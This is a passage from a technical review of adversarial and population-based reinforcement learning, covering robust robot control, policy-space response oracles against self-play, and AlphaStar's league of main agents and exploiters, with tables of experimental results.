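| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
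| Cart and pole, balancing | 498 ± 1 | 498 ± 1 | 499 ± 0.3 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across seeds. The results vary so much across so few seeds that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a few per cent. They do suggest that the advantage against fresh adversaries is neither large nor consistent. The new method's lead is also uncertain, since for the runner it is only about one and a half times its standard error.

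### Several adversaries at once

Making one adversary gradually more rational still leaves the robot facing a single style of attack at any moment. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) illustrate the danger with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops. An adversary that picks a new direction at random every moment doesn't help much, because its gusts cancel out and the robot never learns to expect a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

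Their remedy is to train several adversaries alongside the robot and draw one at random for each episode. Once the robot learns to cancel out a north wind, another adversary can gain an advantage by blowing from the south. All the adversaries learn at the same time, so the method varies the opponents but does not arrange them in a curriculum.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested this by pairing robots with adversaries from other training runs, as in Hanabi cross-play. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against the others. Robots trained with three were robust to the adversaries from every run. The adversaries in a group of three might have been weaker, so the researchers also tested the robots under changed physics.

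They compared adversarial training with domain randomisation, the most common remedy for errors in a simulator. In domain randomisation, the designer lists the properties that might be wrong and chooses a range for each, and the simulator draws new values at the start of every training episode. The robot learns to maximise its average return over these draws, whereas adversarial training aims to maximise its return in the worst case.

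The table gives average returns over ten seeds for three simulated robots. "Known ranges" are the mass and friction ranges that domain randomisation sampled for its training episodes. The researchers also used these ranges to choose settings for the methods. The held-out tests applied extreme friction to different combinations of body parts.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
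|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, known ranges | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, known ranges | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, known ranges | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

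Training against a single adversary made almost no difference within the known ranges. This conflicts with Pinto and colleagues' results, perhaps because Pinto's team had carefully chosen which body parts the adversary could push, whereas here it could only add to the robot's own motor commands. Training against three adversaries worked much better for the hopper, but the number of adversaries hardly mattered for the ant.

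Domain randomisation had the highest return for two of the three robots and by far the lowest for the half-cheetah, even under the conditions it had trained on. The half-cheetah had learned to do well on very slippery floors and did badly on the rest. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method for that robot too. A designer who knows roughly what will vary may therefore do best by randomising it directly. Adversaries are more useful when a good range is hard to choose.

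The hopper's results on the held-out tests improved with up to three adversaries, then roughly declined as more were added, up to the maximum of eleven tried. Total training was fixed, so each extra adversary left less training for the others.

Reddi and colleagues didn't include a population of adversaries in their comparison, so it is unclear whether gradual rationality or variety helps more. The two address different problems. Lowering the temperature helps the robot get started, but the curriculum ends with a single, almost predictable adversary, which the robot can overfit to. Past adversaries could supply some of the missing variety. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a design in which the adversary also learns to reproduce its average past behaviour, as in fictitious play, and reports less overfitting than with the 2017 method.

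### Adversaries that hold back

A newer method by Wu and colleagues restrains the adversary when the robot is already close to falling. The adversary is penalized whenever the robot is in a risky state, for example with its torso below a set height. The difficulty therefore depends on the robot's current state as well as on the stage of training, although the designer has to know which states are risky. When the researchers reversed the penalty for the two-legged runner, so that attacks intensified as the robot stumbled, training became unstable and returns fell.

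Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, make the adversary economise on force. It maximises the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k \|w_k\|^2\big]}$$

where $c_k$ is the robot's cost at step $k$, $w_k$ is the adversary's push, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. A harder push pays off only if the robot's cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force.

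They trained each method 20 times on two balancing tasks. With a two-part pole, a steady sideways force of 4 made their controller fail in 8% of episodes, compared with 54% to 100% for five other methods, including the 2017 method and domain randomisation. At a force of 6, beyond the adversary's limit in training, their controller failed too, in 78% of episodes. With an ordinary pole, their controller had no clear advantage. The 2017 method did better when nothing disturbed the pole, and domain randomisation did better with the worst combination of masses.

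Lee and Lee also trained a controller with random pushes, a baseline missing from Reddi and colleagues' comparison. With the two-part pole, learned pushes prepared the controller for steady forces much better than random pushes did. Across tests with changed masses, however, the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. Training against a learned adversary may help more with unfamiliar forces than with changes to the robot itself.

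Several curricula vary the strength or frequency of disturbances. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) trains drones against an adversary whose strength rises in fixed steps up to a maximum. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares schedules for how often disturbances occur. Steadily increasing their frequency made simulated robots worse at moving when undisturbed, while adjusting it to the robot's performance largely avoided this. This supports tying the pace of the curriculum to the robot's progress, as Reddi and colleagues do.

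Gains from learning itself can also be mistaken for gains from a curriculum. Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026), in *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with pushes from six directions and report that it survived 77% of disturbances, against 50% for a conventional controller. The conventional controller had no learned component, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the curriculum from that of learning.

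### Tests on real robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One had guided the robot through real underground terrain in a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The adversary could issue misleading movement commands and add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own tilt. This was enough to destabilise the robot on flat ground, in simulation and in reality. Tilt errors this large are realistic, since the researchers measured almost 3 degrees during ordinary indoor walking.

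They then trained the controller further, replacing random disturbances with a learned adversary 5% of the time. New adversaries trained against the improved controller couldn't topple it in simulation or on the real robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot still followed commands about as accurately as before. A stronger adversary might have succeeded in toppling it.

An experiment with a simpler controller in simulation shows that training against one adversary can leave a robot vulnerable to another. The first adversary could push the robot to only one side. After the robot had trained against it, a new adversary that could push to both sides toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing to the side the first had never used. Shi and colleagues stopped there, whereas researchers working on Go continued through nine rounds of attack and defence.

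Random disturbances were a poor substitute for a learned adversary, even as a test. Four standard push tests never toppled the simpler controller in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary succeeded every time. Only 3 of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics toppled it within five minutes. The adversary's success depended on its goal, because when Shi and colleagues gave it the negative of the robot's reward, as in the zero-sum game of Pinto and colleagues, it made the robot walk badly instead of making it fall.

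In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial training with domain randomisation on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. The adversary disturbed the robot's sensors and motors but was penalised for each attack, so it learned to wait for vulnerable moments, such as the first step onto a staircase. An adversary that attacked all the time made the robot overcautious, and when those attacks were strong, the robot ended up performing worse in undisturbed conditions than one trained with domain randomisation.

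The humanoid crossed each type of terrain 20 times with each controller:

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

The differences on slopes and stairs are too large to attribute to chance, but each difference on the other terrains, taken alone, could be due to chance. All the terrains are real surfaces that neither the adversary nor the designer had modelled exactly, so they test changed physics better than a new friction value in the same simulator would. However, the adversarial training started from an already trained policy, so extra practice may explain part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues alternated between training the robot and training the adversary but didn't make the adversary gradually more rational, so their results support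 the use of a learned adversary on real robots but not the temperature curriculum in particular.

In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a second robot protects, guides and disturbs a real humanoid, rather than a simulated one, while it learns. The second robot carries out the training schedule automatically, but people still have to design and tune that schedule for each task.

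## Response oracles against plain self-play in grid, card and board games

In the robot studies, the designer decided in advance how to choose an adversary, for example by drawing one of three at random. In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues proposed calculating the opponent mixture from how well the stored policies do against one another. Their method, policy-space response oracles, greatly reduced overfitting to training partners in a simple shooting game. But in the largest comparison since, it did much worse than ordinary self-play with well-chosen settings.

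### Building a population from a payoff table

An oracle, in this context, is any procedure that finds a best response. Lanctot and colleagues use deep reinforcement learning. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Give each player a population of one policy, which moves at random.
2. Let the stored policies play one another, and record their average scores in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to calculate an opponent mixture for each player.
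4. Train a new policy for each player, drawing an opponent from the other player's mixture at the start of every episode.
5. Add the new policies to the populations, simulate the missing entries in the table, and go back to step 3.

Several older algorithms fit this scheme and differ only in step 3. Suppose both players have the same three policies in a zero-sum game. On average, policy 2 beats policy 1 by 0.8 points, policy 3 beats policy 2 by 0.2, and policy 1 beats policy 3 by 0.4. The next policy would then train against one of these mixtures:

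| Algorithm | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fictitious play | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Double oracle | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |

Only double oracle uses the scores. It mixes the policies according to the equilibrium of the table, and all three policies average exactly zero against that mixture. Ordinary simultaneous training also fits the scheme, because it puts all the weight on the policy that is still learning.

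Lanctot and colleagues saw problems with both fictitious play and double oracle. Fictitious play pays no attention to how good the stored policies are. Double oracle has the weakness mentioned earlier, that it gives no practice outside equilibrium play. As a compromise, they adjust the weights step by step and keep every policy in the mixture. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' mixtures and $A$ is the first player's payoff table, the weight of policy $k$ changes at the rate

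$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = x_k\big[(Ay)_k - x^\top A y\big]$$

The bracket is the policy's average score minus the mixture's average score, so policies that do better than average gain weight. After each step, the algorithm raises any weight that has fallen below a minimum of $\gamma$ divided by the number of policies. With ten policies and $\gamma = 0.4$, each policy plays at least 4% of the episodes.

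### Training the levels in parallel

Running the stages one after another is slow, and each new policy has to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues therefore built a parallel version, which they call deep cognitive hierarchies. The designer fixes the number of levels in advance, and a separate process trains one policy for each player at each level. Every process regularly saves its policy to a shared disk and loads recent copies of the other policies. Each policy trains against a mixture of policies from its own level and below, with a random policy at level 0.

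This version also does not need the payoff table, which becomes huge with many players (a million entries for six players with ten policies each). Instead, each process maintains running estimates of the policies' scores and uses them to update its mixture. Because the copies are always slightly out of date, the result only approximates the original algorithm.

Cui and colleagues' Hanabi agents also did better when all levels trained at once, perhaps because their partners kept changing. The same effect may have contributed to Lanctot and colleagues' results in grid games, where they report only the parallel version.

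### Overfitting to a training partner

Each grid game has two players, who see only the area around them, mostly in front. In laser tag, a player who hits the other twice with a light beam earns 1 point and sends the other back to a starting position. In a second game the players collect apples, and in a third they both earn a point when each has reached a destination.

To measure overfitting, Lanctot and colleagues used a cross-play test. They paired the first player from each training run with the second player from every run, and recorded the two players' combined score over 100 episodes. If $\bar D$ is the average for players from the same run and $\bar O$ the average for players from different runs, the proportional loss is

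$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

They call this problem joint policy correlation, and measure it by dividing the usual cross-play gap by the score with training partners. The table compares independent learners, which train at the same time, with ten-level deep cognitive hierarchies. The percentages are calculated from the average scores.

| Game | Independent, same run | Independent, other runs | Loss | Hierarchy, same run | Hierarchy, other runs | Loss |
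|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, first map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Laser tag, second map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Laser tag, third map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 1% |
| Destinations | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | none |

(For the second map, the paper prints losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match its own average scores.)

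The maps get larger from the first to the third, so players see a smaller share of each and have to guess more about where the other player is. Independent learners apparently learned where their own training partner tended to go, which didn't help them with anyone else. The hierarchy removed most of the loss on all three maps.

Players lose no points when tagged in this game, so the combined score is the number of successful tags. A lower score between agents that weren't trained together means that they tag each other less often. The experiment didn't pair an agent from the hierarchy with an independent learner, so it doesn't show which would win.

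The hierarchy did worse than independent learners in the games where overfitting wasn't a problem. Even with partners from other runs, it scored 6% less when collecting apples and 14% less when walking to destinations. It also needed 20 learning processes per run, compared with two for independent learners.

These results come from drawing one of the stored policies for each episode. When Lanctot and colleagues used only the top-level policy, the losses on the three laser tag maps were 14.7%, 27% and 11.8%. Drawing from the stored policies was clearly better on the first two maps, but using only the top-level policy was slightly better on the third. On that third map, increasing the number of levels from three to five reduced the loss from 24.6% to 15.6%, but increasing it to ten reduced the loss only to 15.0%.

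### Safe play or profitable play in a small poker game

Lanctot and colleagues also tested both versions of their method in Leduc poker, a simplified game with a six-card deck. They compared them with neural fictitious self-play, in which one network learns a best response and another learns to imitate the average of the past best responses. Exploitability fell faster at first with both versions of their method but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable.

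However, the new methods won more against fixed opponents, which were a random player and two versions of a strategy close to equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their agents had learned to recognise and exploit weaknesses during a game. The best minimum weight, $\gamma$, also depended on the goal. Setting it to 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while 0.1 gave the highest winnings against the fixed opponents.

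### Seven thousand training runs

Leduc poker has only 936 information states, meaning situations a player can tell apart. An agent can visit each one many times and learn almost exact probabilities, whereas in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Researchers often used small games anyway because exact exploitability was hard to calculate in larger ones.

Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that calculates it for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. One is liar's dice, in which two players each secretly roll two five-sided dice and bid on the combined result. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex (a game of connecting opposite sides of a board), played on nine cells by players who can't see each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who chooses an occupied cell loses the turn, and in the others the player chooses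 again.

Exploitability here is the average score of a worst-case opponent that plays each side half the time. At 0 the opponent breaks even, and at 1 it wins every game.

Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 random combinations of settings with three seeds each, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five of each 50 with ten new seeds, for another 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

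| Algorithm | How it learns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | self-play with policy gradients | lowest overall, roughly level with one another |
| R-NaD | self-play with a pull towards a reference policy | close to the best in some cases, usually higher |
| Neural fictitious self-play | best responses to an average of past policies | close to the best in some cases, usually higher |
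| Policy-space response oracles | best responses to the equilibrium of the payoff table | high, with occasional success in Hex |
| ESCHER | adjusts action probabilities according to past regret | high in all five games |

Policy-gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), directly adjust a network's action probabilities to raise the expected return. None of the population-based or regret-based algorithms outperformed these simpler methods.

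Rudolph and colleagues also had the trained agents play one another, and the policy-gradient agents again matched or beat the rest. This is evidence of robustness beyond the worst case, because these agents had trained only through self-play and were facing opponents trained by different methods.

### Why self-play did so well

Plain self-play can go round in circles in such games, just as iterated best response does in rock-paper-scissors. Magnetic mirror descent, one of the three successful methods, has two safeguards against this. Its next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is the one that maximises

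$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The first term is the expected value of the chosen action. The second pulls the policy towards a reference policy $\rho$. If $\rho$ is random play, this works much like an entropy bonus, the reward for unpredictability used in the robot curricula. The third limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO and PPG have the same three components in slightly different forms, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected that they would also do well with a large enough entropy bonus.

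The results fit that explanation. On average, exploitability was lowest with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier studies that found self-play weak may therefore have tested it with poor settings.

A larger entropy bonus also helped Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi agents play with partners they had not trained with. In both cases, unpredictable self-play gave much of the benefit expected from a population of opponents. It might also have helped the independent learners in laser tag, which would have reduced the hierarchy's advantage.

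### How badly the response oracles did

The next table shows the exploitability of response oracles in the four board games. Rudolph and colleagues first trained each new policy for 125 to 8,000 games, depending on the run, then tried training runs 20 times longer. "Best tenth" is the exploitability that the best 10% of settings reached or beat.

| Game | Short stages, best tenth | Short stages, median | Long stages, best tenth | Long stages, median |
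|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tic-tac-toe | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe, abrupt | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Hidden Hex | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Hidden Hex, abrupt | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

With typical settings, the worst-case opponent won nearly every game. For comparison, magnetic mirror descent reached about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in the abrupt version of Hex. (Those two figures come from a separate check that used trained adversaries, so the true values may be somewhat higher.)

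Longer stages made the results worse, even though they should give better best responses. This is probably because they leave time for fewer stages. If a game lasts about ten moves, training one policy for each player over 160,000 games takes 3.2 million steps, so the whole run fits only three stages. An opponent that knows such a small population can easily find its weaknesses.

The occasional successes in Hex also make sense, because the first player in the ordinary hidden version has a deterministic strategy that always wins. A population needs to contain only that one policy to be unexploitable, whereas the other games require a balanced mixture of policies.

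### What the comparison leaves open

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim that self-play is always better. Four of their five games are quite similar, and the ranking of the algorithms varied even among those five. They tested only the original version of policy-space response oracles, although dozens of variants exist. In preliminary runs beyond 10 million steps, exploitability was still falling for all the algorithms, so some might have caught up with more training.

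The comparison also changed more than the choice of opponents, because the response oracles found best responses through deep Q-learning and the policy-gradient methods did not. The response oracles may have had unsuitable settings as well. Tuning multiplied most default settings by a factor between 1/8 and 8, which gave the response oracles learning rates from 0.00125 to 0.08. Lanctot and colleagues had found the learning rate to be the most important setting in Leduc poker and chose 0.0005, which is below that range. They used a different learning algorithm, so their value might not have suited these games, but a wider search could have helped.

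All five games are also strictly competitive, so the comparison provides little evidence about cooperation with unfamiliar partners, which is closer to what the grid games tested.

### The price of a stage

Even with better settings, each stage of the method would involve two complete reinforcement learning problems in a two-player game. The payoff table also requires many more games as the population grows. The software that Rudolph and colleagues used simulates 1,000 games per pair of policies by default. With 50 policies per player there are 2,500 pairs, which takes 2.5 million games. Training all 100 policies for the default 1,000 games each would take only 100,000.

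A population can need many stages even if every best response is exact. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play with exact best responses for 512 stages. Fictitious play solved the ordinary version of hidden Hex, but exploitability was still 0.10 in hidden tic-tac-toe, 0.19 in abrupt Hex and 0.29 in abrupt tic-tac-toe. A method that adjusts the probabilities at each decision according to past regret reduced exploitability to about 0.001 or less in the same number of rounds.

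Double oracle can be even slower, as in the number-naming game described earlier. Zhang and Sandholm prove exponential lower bounds on the number of stages for two broad classes of games with several moves and hidden information. Their results depend on how the algorithm breaks ties between equally good responses or equilibria.

*Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), notes that the mixture of strategies that double oracle produces can become more exploitable from one stage to the next. In the worst case, this continues until the final stage, when the algorithm reaches equilibrium. A designer who stops early may therefore end up with a worse mixture than an earlier stage produced.

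### Reusing what earlier stages learned

One way to make stages cheaper is to avoid relearning how to beat familiar opponents. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, trained each new policy only against the newest opponent and kept the resulting action values. To respond to a mixture $\sigma$ of opponents, the agent averages the stored values:

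$$Q(o,a \mid \sigma) = \sum_j \sigma_j\, Q(o,a \mid \pi_j)$$

Here $Q(o,a \mid \pi_j)$ is the value of action $a$ after observation $o$ when the opponent is $\pi_j$. The average is an approximation because each stored value is for an agent that then plays the best response to that particular opponent, and in practice the agent may not know which opponent it faces.

A second version instead averages the opponents' action values to build one new opponent, then trains the learner against it. This can avoid wasting a stage on finding a response much like one already in the population.

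When evaluating a run, Smith and colleagues let the opponent switch to policies from separate runs as well as from that run, because a run that had found only weak policies would otherwise look hard to exploit. In Leduc poker and two apple-gathering games, both versions did at least as well as the original method with much less simulation.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, by Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), describes a method that shares training games between players. Normally, each player's best response needs its own training games. Here, the algorithm records games in which all players follow their current mixtures, and every player learns from those recordings. This halves the number of training games with two players and saves more when there are more players.

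The simplest form worked in a tiny poker game but not in Leduc poker, where its exploitability stopped falling too early. The recordings cover only games in which everyone plays as before, so they contain little evidence about moves that a better policy would make. Bighashdel and colleagues fixed this by having the players use their new, half-trained responses part of the time. With this change, the method came close to the standard method's results in Leduc poker, using 1 million training games instead of 2 million. Training the players separately at every tenth stage closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million games.

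They also prove that the method ends near equilibrium. If the players deviate from their mixtures with probability $\delta$, each learns a response within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and payoffs span a range $R$, then no player can gain more than $\varepsilon + 2R\delta$ by changing policy. But the experiments worked best with $\delta = 0.5$, where this bound is $\varepsilon + R$. The theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, because no player can gain more than $R$ anyway.

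### Searching beyond the current table

Another approach is to make more progress at each stage. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first proves a limit on rules that calculate the opponent mixture from the payoff table alone, including fictitious play and double oracle. For any such rule and any number of strategies $N$, there is a game in which the rule either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. The payoff table doesn't show which of the strategies missing from it would be most useful.

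In some of these games, $S + 2$ stages can be enough for a rule with access to all the payoffs, where $S$ is the number of strategies the equilibrium uses. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses one, that means at most 3 stages instead of 99.

Nobody can see all the payoffs of a large game, so the researchers estimate what each possible addition would achieve. Their algorithm draws several random mixtures of the stored policies and trains a response to each, using one network for all of them. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be after adding each response, and keeps the most useful one. They measure a population $\Pi$ by the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can reach:

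$$\text{PE}(\Pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi)} \text{exploitability}(\sigma)$$

where $\Delta(\Pi)$ is the set of possible mixtures. To estimate this value, the algorithm trains an adversary while adjusting the mixture against it. The adversary then joins the population too, so each round adds two policies.

The table shows this measure in a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players secretly bid cards to win prizes. All the methods had the same number of training steps, and the new method's total includes the steps it used to choose between candidates.

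| Method | 19.2 million steps | 38.4 million | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double oracle | 0.579 | 0.411 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Fictitious play | 0.500 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| Best earlier variant | 0.244 | 0.212 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global search | 0.305 | 0.160 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

Global search did better with 38.4 million steps than double oracle did with four times as many. At first it was behind the best earlier variant, probably because choosing between candidates uses training steps. In the tiny poker game, double oracle was slightly better overall. When Zhang and colleagues chose candidates at random instead, much of the benefit disappeared. The improvement therefore depends on estimating what each policy would add, not just on training a wider range of policies.

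These figures describe the best possible mixture of each population, and finding that mixture takes extra work. Global search is also limited to best responses to mixtures of the existing policies. In the number-naming game, every such response is at most one higher than the largest number so far, so global search would climb just as slowly there, even though naming the largest allowed number is an equilibrium.

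### The missing comparison with self-play

Neither reply from 2026 overturns the earlier result. Zhang and colleagues compared global search only with other response oracles, so their results don't show whether global search would beat self-play with a large entropy bonus.

Bighashdel and colleagues compared response oracles with simpler methods in three games where simulated particles chase, push or mislead one another. Response oracles, with or without shared experience, were harder to exploit than agents that simply learned at the same time. But those agents used learning algorithms whose policies always choose the same action in the same situation, while a population can randomise between policies. The exploitability figures were also estimates from newly trained adversaries, averaged over three seeds. A policy-gradient method with an entropy bonus would be a stronger baseline, because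 it can learn to randomise without a population.

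## Leagues of past selves in StarCraft II and in language-model training

Response oracles calculate the opponent mixture from a table of how the stored policies perform against one another. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, used a simpler rule that gave it more practice against the stored opponents it lost to most often. DeepMind also trained some agents only to find weaknesses in others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) calls this collection of learning agents and frozen copies a league.

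In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and players see an opponent's units only when their own units are near enough. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Every kind of unit is strong against some others and weak against the rest. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its current self can therefore cycle through the same strategies, forgetting how to beat those it no longer meets.

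### Main agents and exploiters

Every agent in the league started as a network trained to imitate people using 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained at the same time by reinforcement learning. Each race had one main agent, which would later play against people, and three "exploiters". The system periodically froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a new opponent. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

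| Agent | Training opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | every 2 billion steps | keeps learning |
| Main exploiter | current main agents, with past copies of them as easier practice | after beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | starts again from human imitation |
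| League exploiter | all past players | after beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | starts again 25% of the time |

DeepMind compares the exploiters to a friend who helps someone practise by trying one particular strategy on them. An exploiter may depend on a single surprise attack and lose to anyone who expects it, but it exposes a weakness in the main agent. Resetting the exploiter to a policy that imitates humans gives it a chance to find a different weakness. A main exploiter is much like a fresh adversary, except that the main agent is still learning and can respond.

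### Drawing opponents by win rate

Let $x_B$ be the probability that the learner beats stored player $B$. The league draws $B$ as the next opponent with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. The default weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that the learner usually loses to, and a larger $p$ favours them more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use $f(x) = x(1-x)$ instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. Vinyals and colleagues call the method prioritised fictitious self-play. The table shows how often a learner would meet three opponents that it beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time.

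| Learner's win rate | Equal shares | $1-x$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

With the squared weighting, the learner spends 71% of its games on the opponent it usually loses to and wins only 29% of its practice games overall, compared with 53% if it played each opponent equally often. As $p$ increases further, nearly all the games go to the hardest opponent, so training shifts from maximizing the average score towards maximizing the worst-case score. The $x(1-x)$ weighting avoids spending too much time on opponents that are far too strong. A learner can learn very little from such opponents, as happened with the robots that an adversary kept knocking over.

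Weighting matters more in a large league. Suppose a main agent beats 899 stored players 95% of the time but beats one new exploiter only 5% of the time. With equal weights, it would meet that exploiter in one of every 900 games on average, so the weakness would barely lower its average win rate. With weights of $1-x$, the exploiter would be the opponent in about 2% of games, and with $(1-x)^2$, in about 29%.

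All these weightings give zero weight to an opponent that the learner always beats. If the learner then forgets how to beat it, the learner's own games won't show the problem. AlphaStar's league ran extra evaluation games to keep its win rates up to date, and reserved some training games for opponents that a main agent had forgotten how to beat. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) describes a newer league for another strategy game. This league uses $x(1-x)$ but draws 10% of opponents uniformly from all stored players, so every stored player continues to appear.

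### Removing parts of the league

Vinyals and colleagues tested each part of the design in a smaller version of the league, with one race, one map and $10^{10}$ training steps. They gave the resulting agents Elo ratings based on games against a fixed set of test agents. Some of the test agents followed 17 hand-picked human strategies, and the other 40 were early players from the full league.

The first experiment trained only main agents and varied their opponents. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

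| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, equal shares | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by win rate | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Removing past versions from the combined design lowered the agent's rating by only 21 points, but the lowest win rate fell from 71% to 46%. The self-play agent was almost as strong on average but had forgotten how to beat some of its past versions. Training only against past versions prevented this but made the agent much weaker, at least within this training budget. Past checkpoints also slowed learning in the card game Big 2, but the difference was smaller. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* reports that self-play agents won 43.5% of games against the strongest scripted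 opponent, compared with 40.6% for agents trained against checkpoints.

The last column measures forgetting, which is only one kind of weakness. Each agent faces its own past versions, so a weak agent has weak opponents, and none of the opponents is new.

The second experiment added the exploiters. The last column of its results measures how exploitable a whole league is. Each of two leagues is represented by an equilibrium mixture of its players, and the score is how well one league's mixture does against the other's.

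| League | Elo rating of main agents | Score of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Without exploiters, the main agents were rated 284 points lower. A player with a 284-point lead would win 67% of games by the paper's exact formula for turning ratings into win rates, or 76% by its approximate formula. The league's score fell even more sharply, from 62% to 6%.

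The league scores don't show that the main agents became so much harder to exploit. A league's mixture can include its exploiters, and an exploiter that beats the other league's players raises the score even if the main agents are no better. People who played AlphaStar faced a single main agent rather than a mixture. The Elo ratings are better evidence, but 20 of the test agents were league exploiters, much like those the best-rated agents had trained with. Training exploiters also takes extra computing power, which might have helped if the designers had used it to train the main agents instead.

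Human data made a much larger difference to average strength than the choice of opponents:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| Also rewards for following recorded human strategies | 1,540 |

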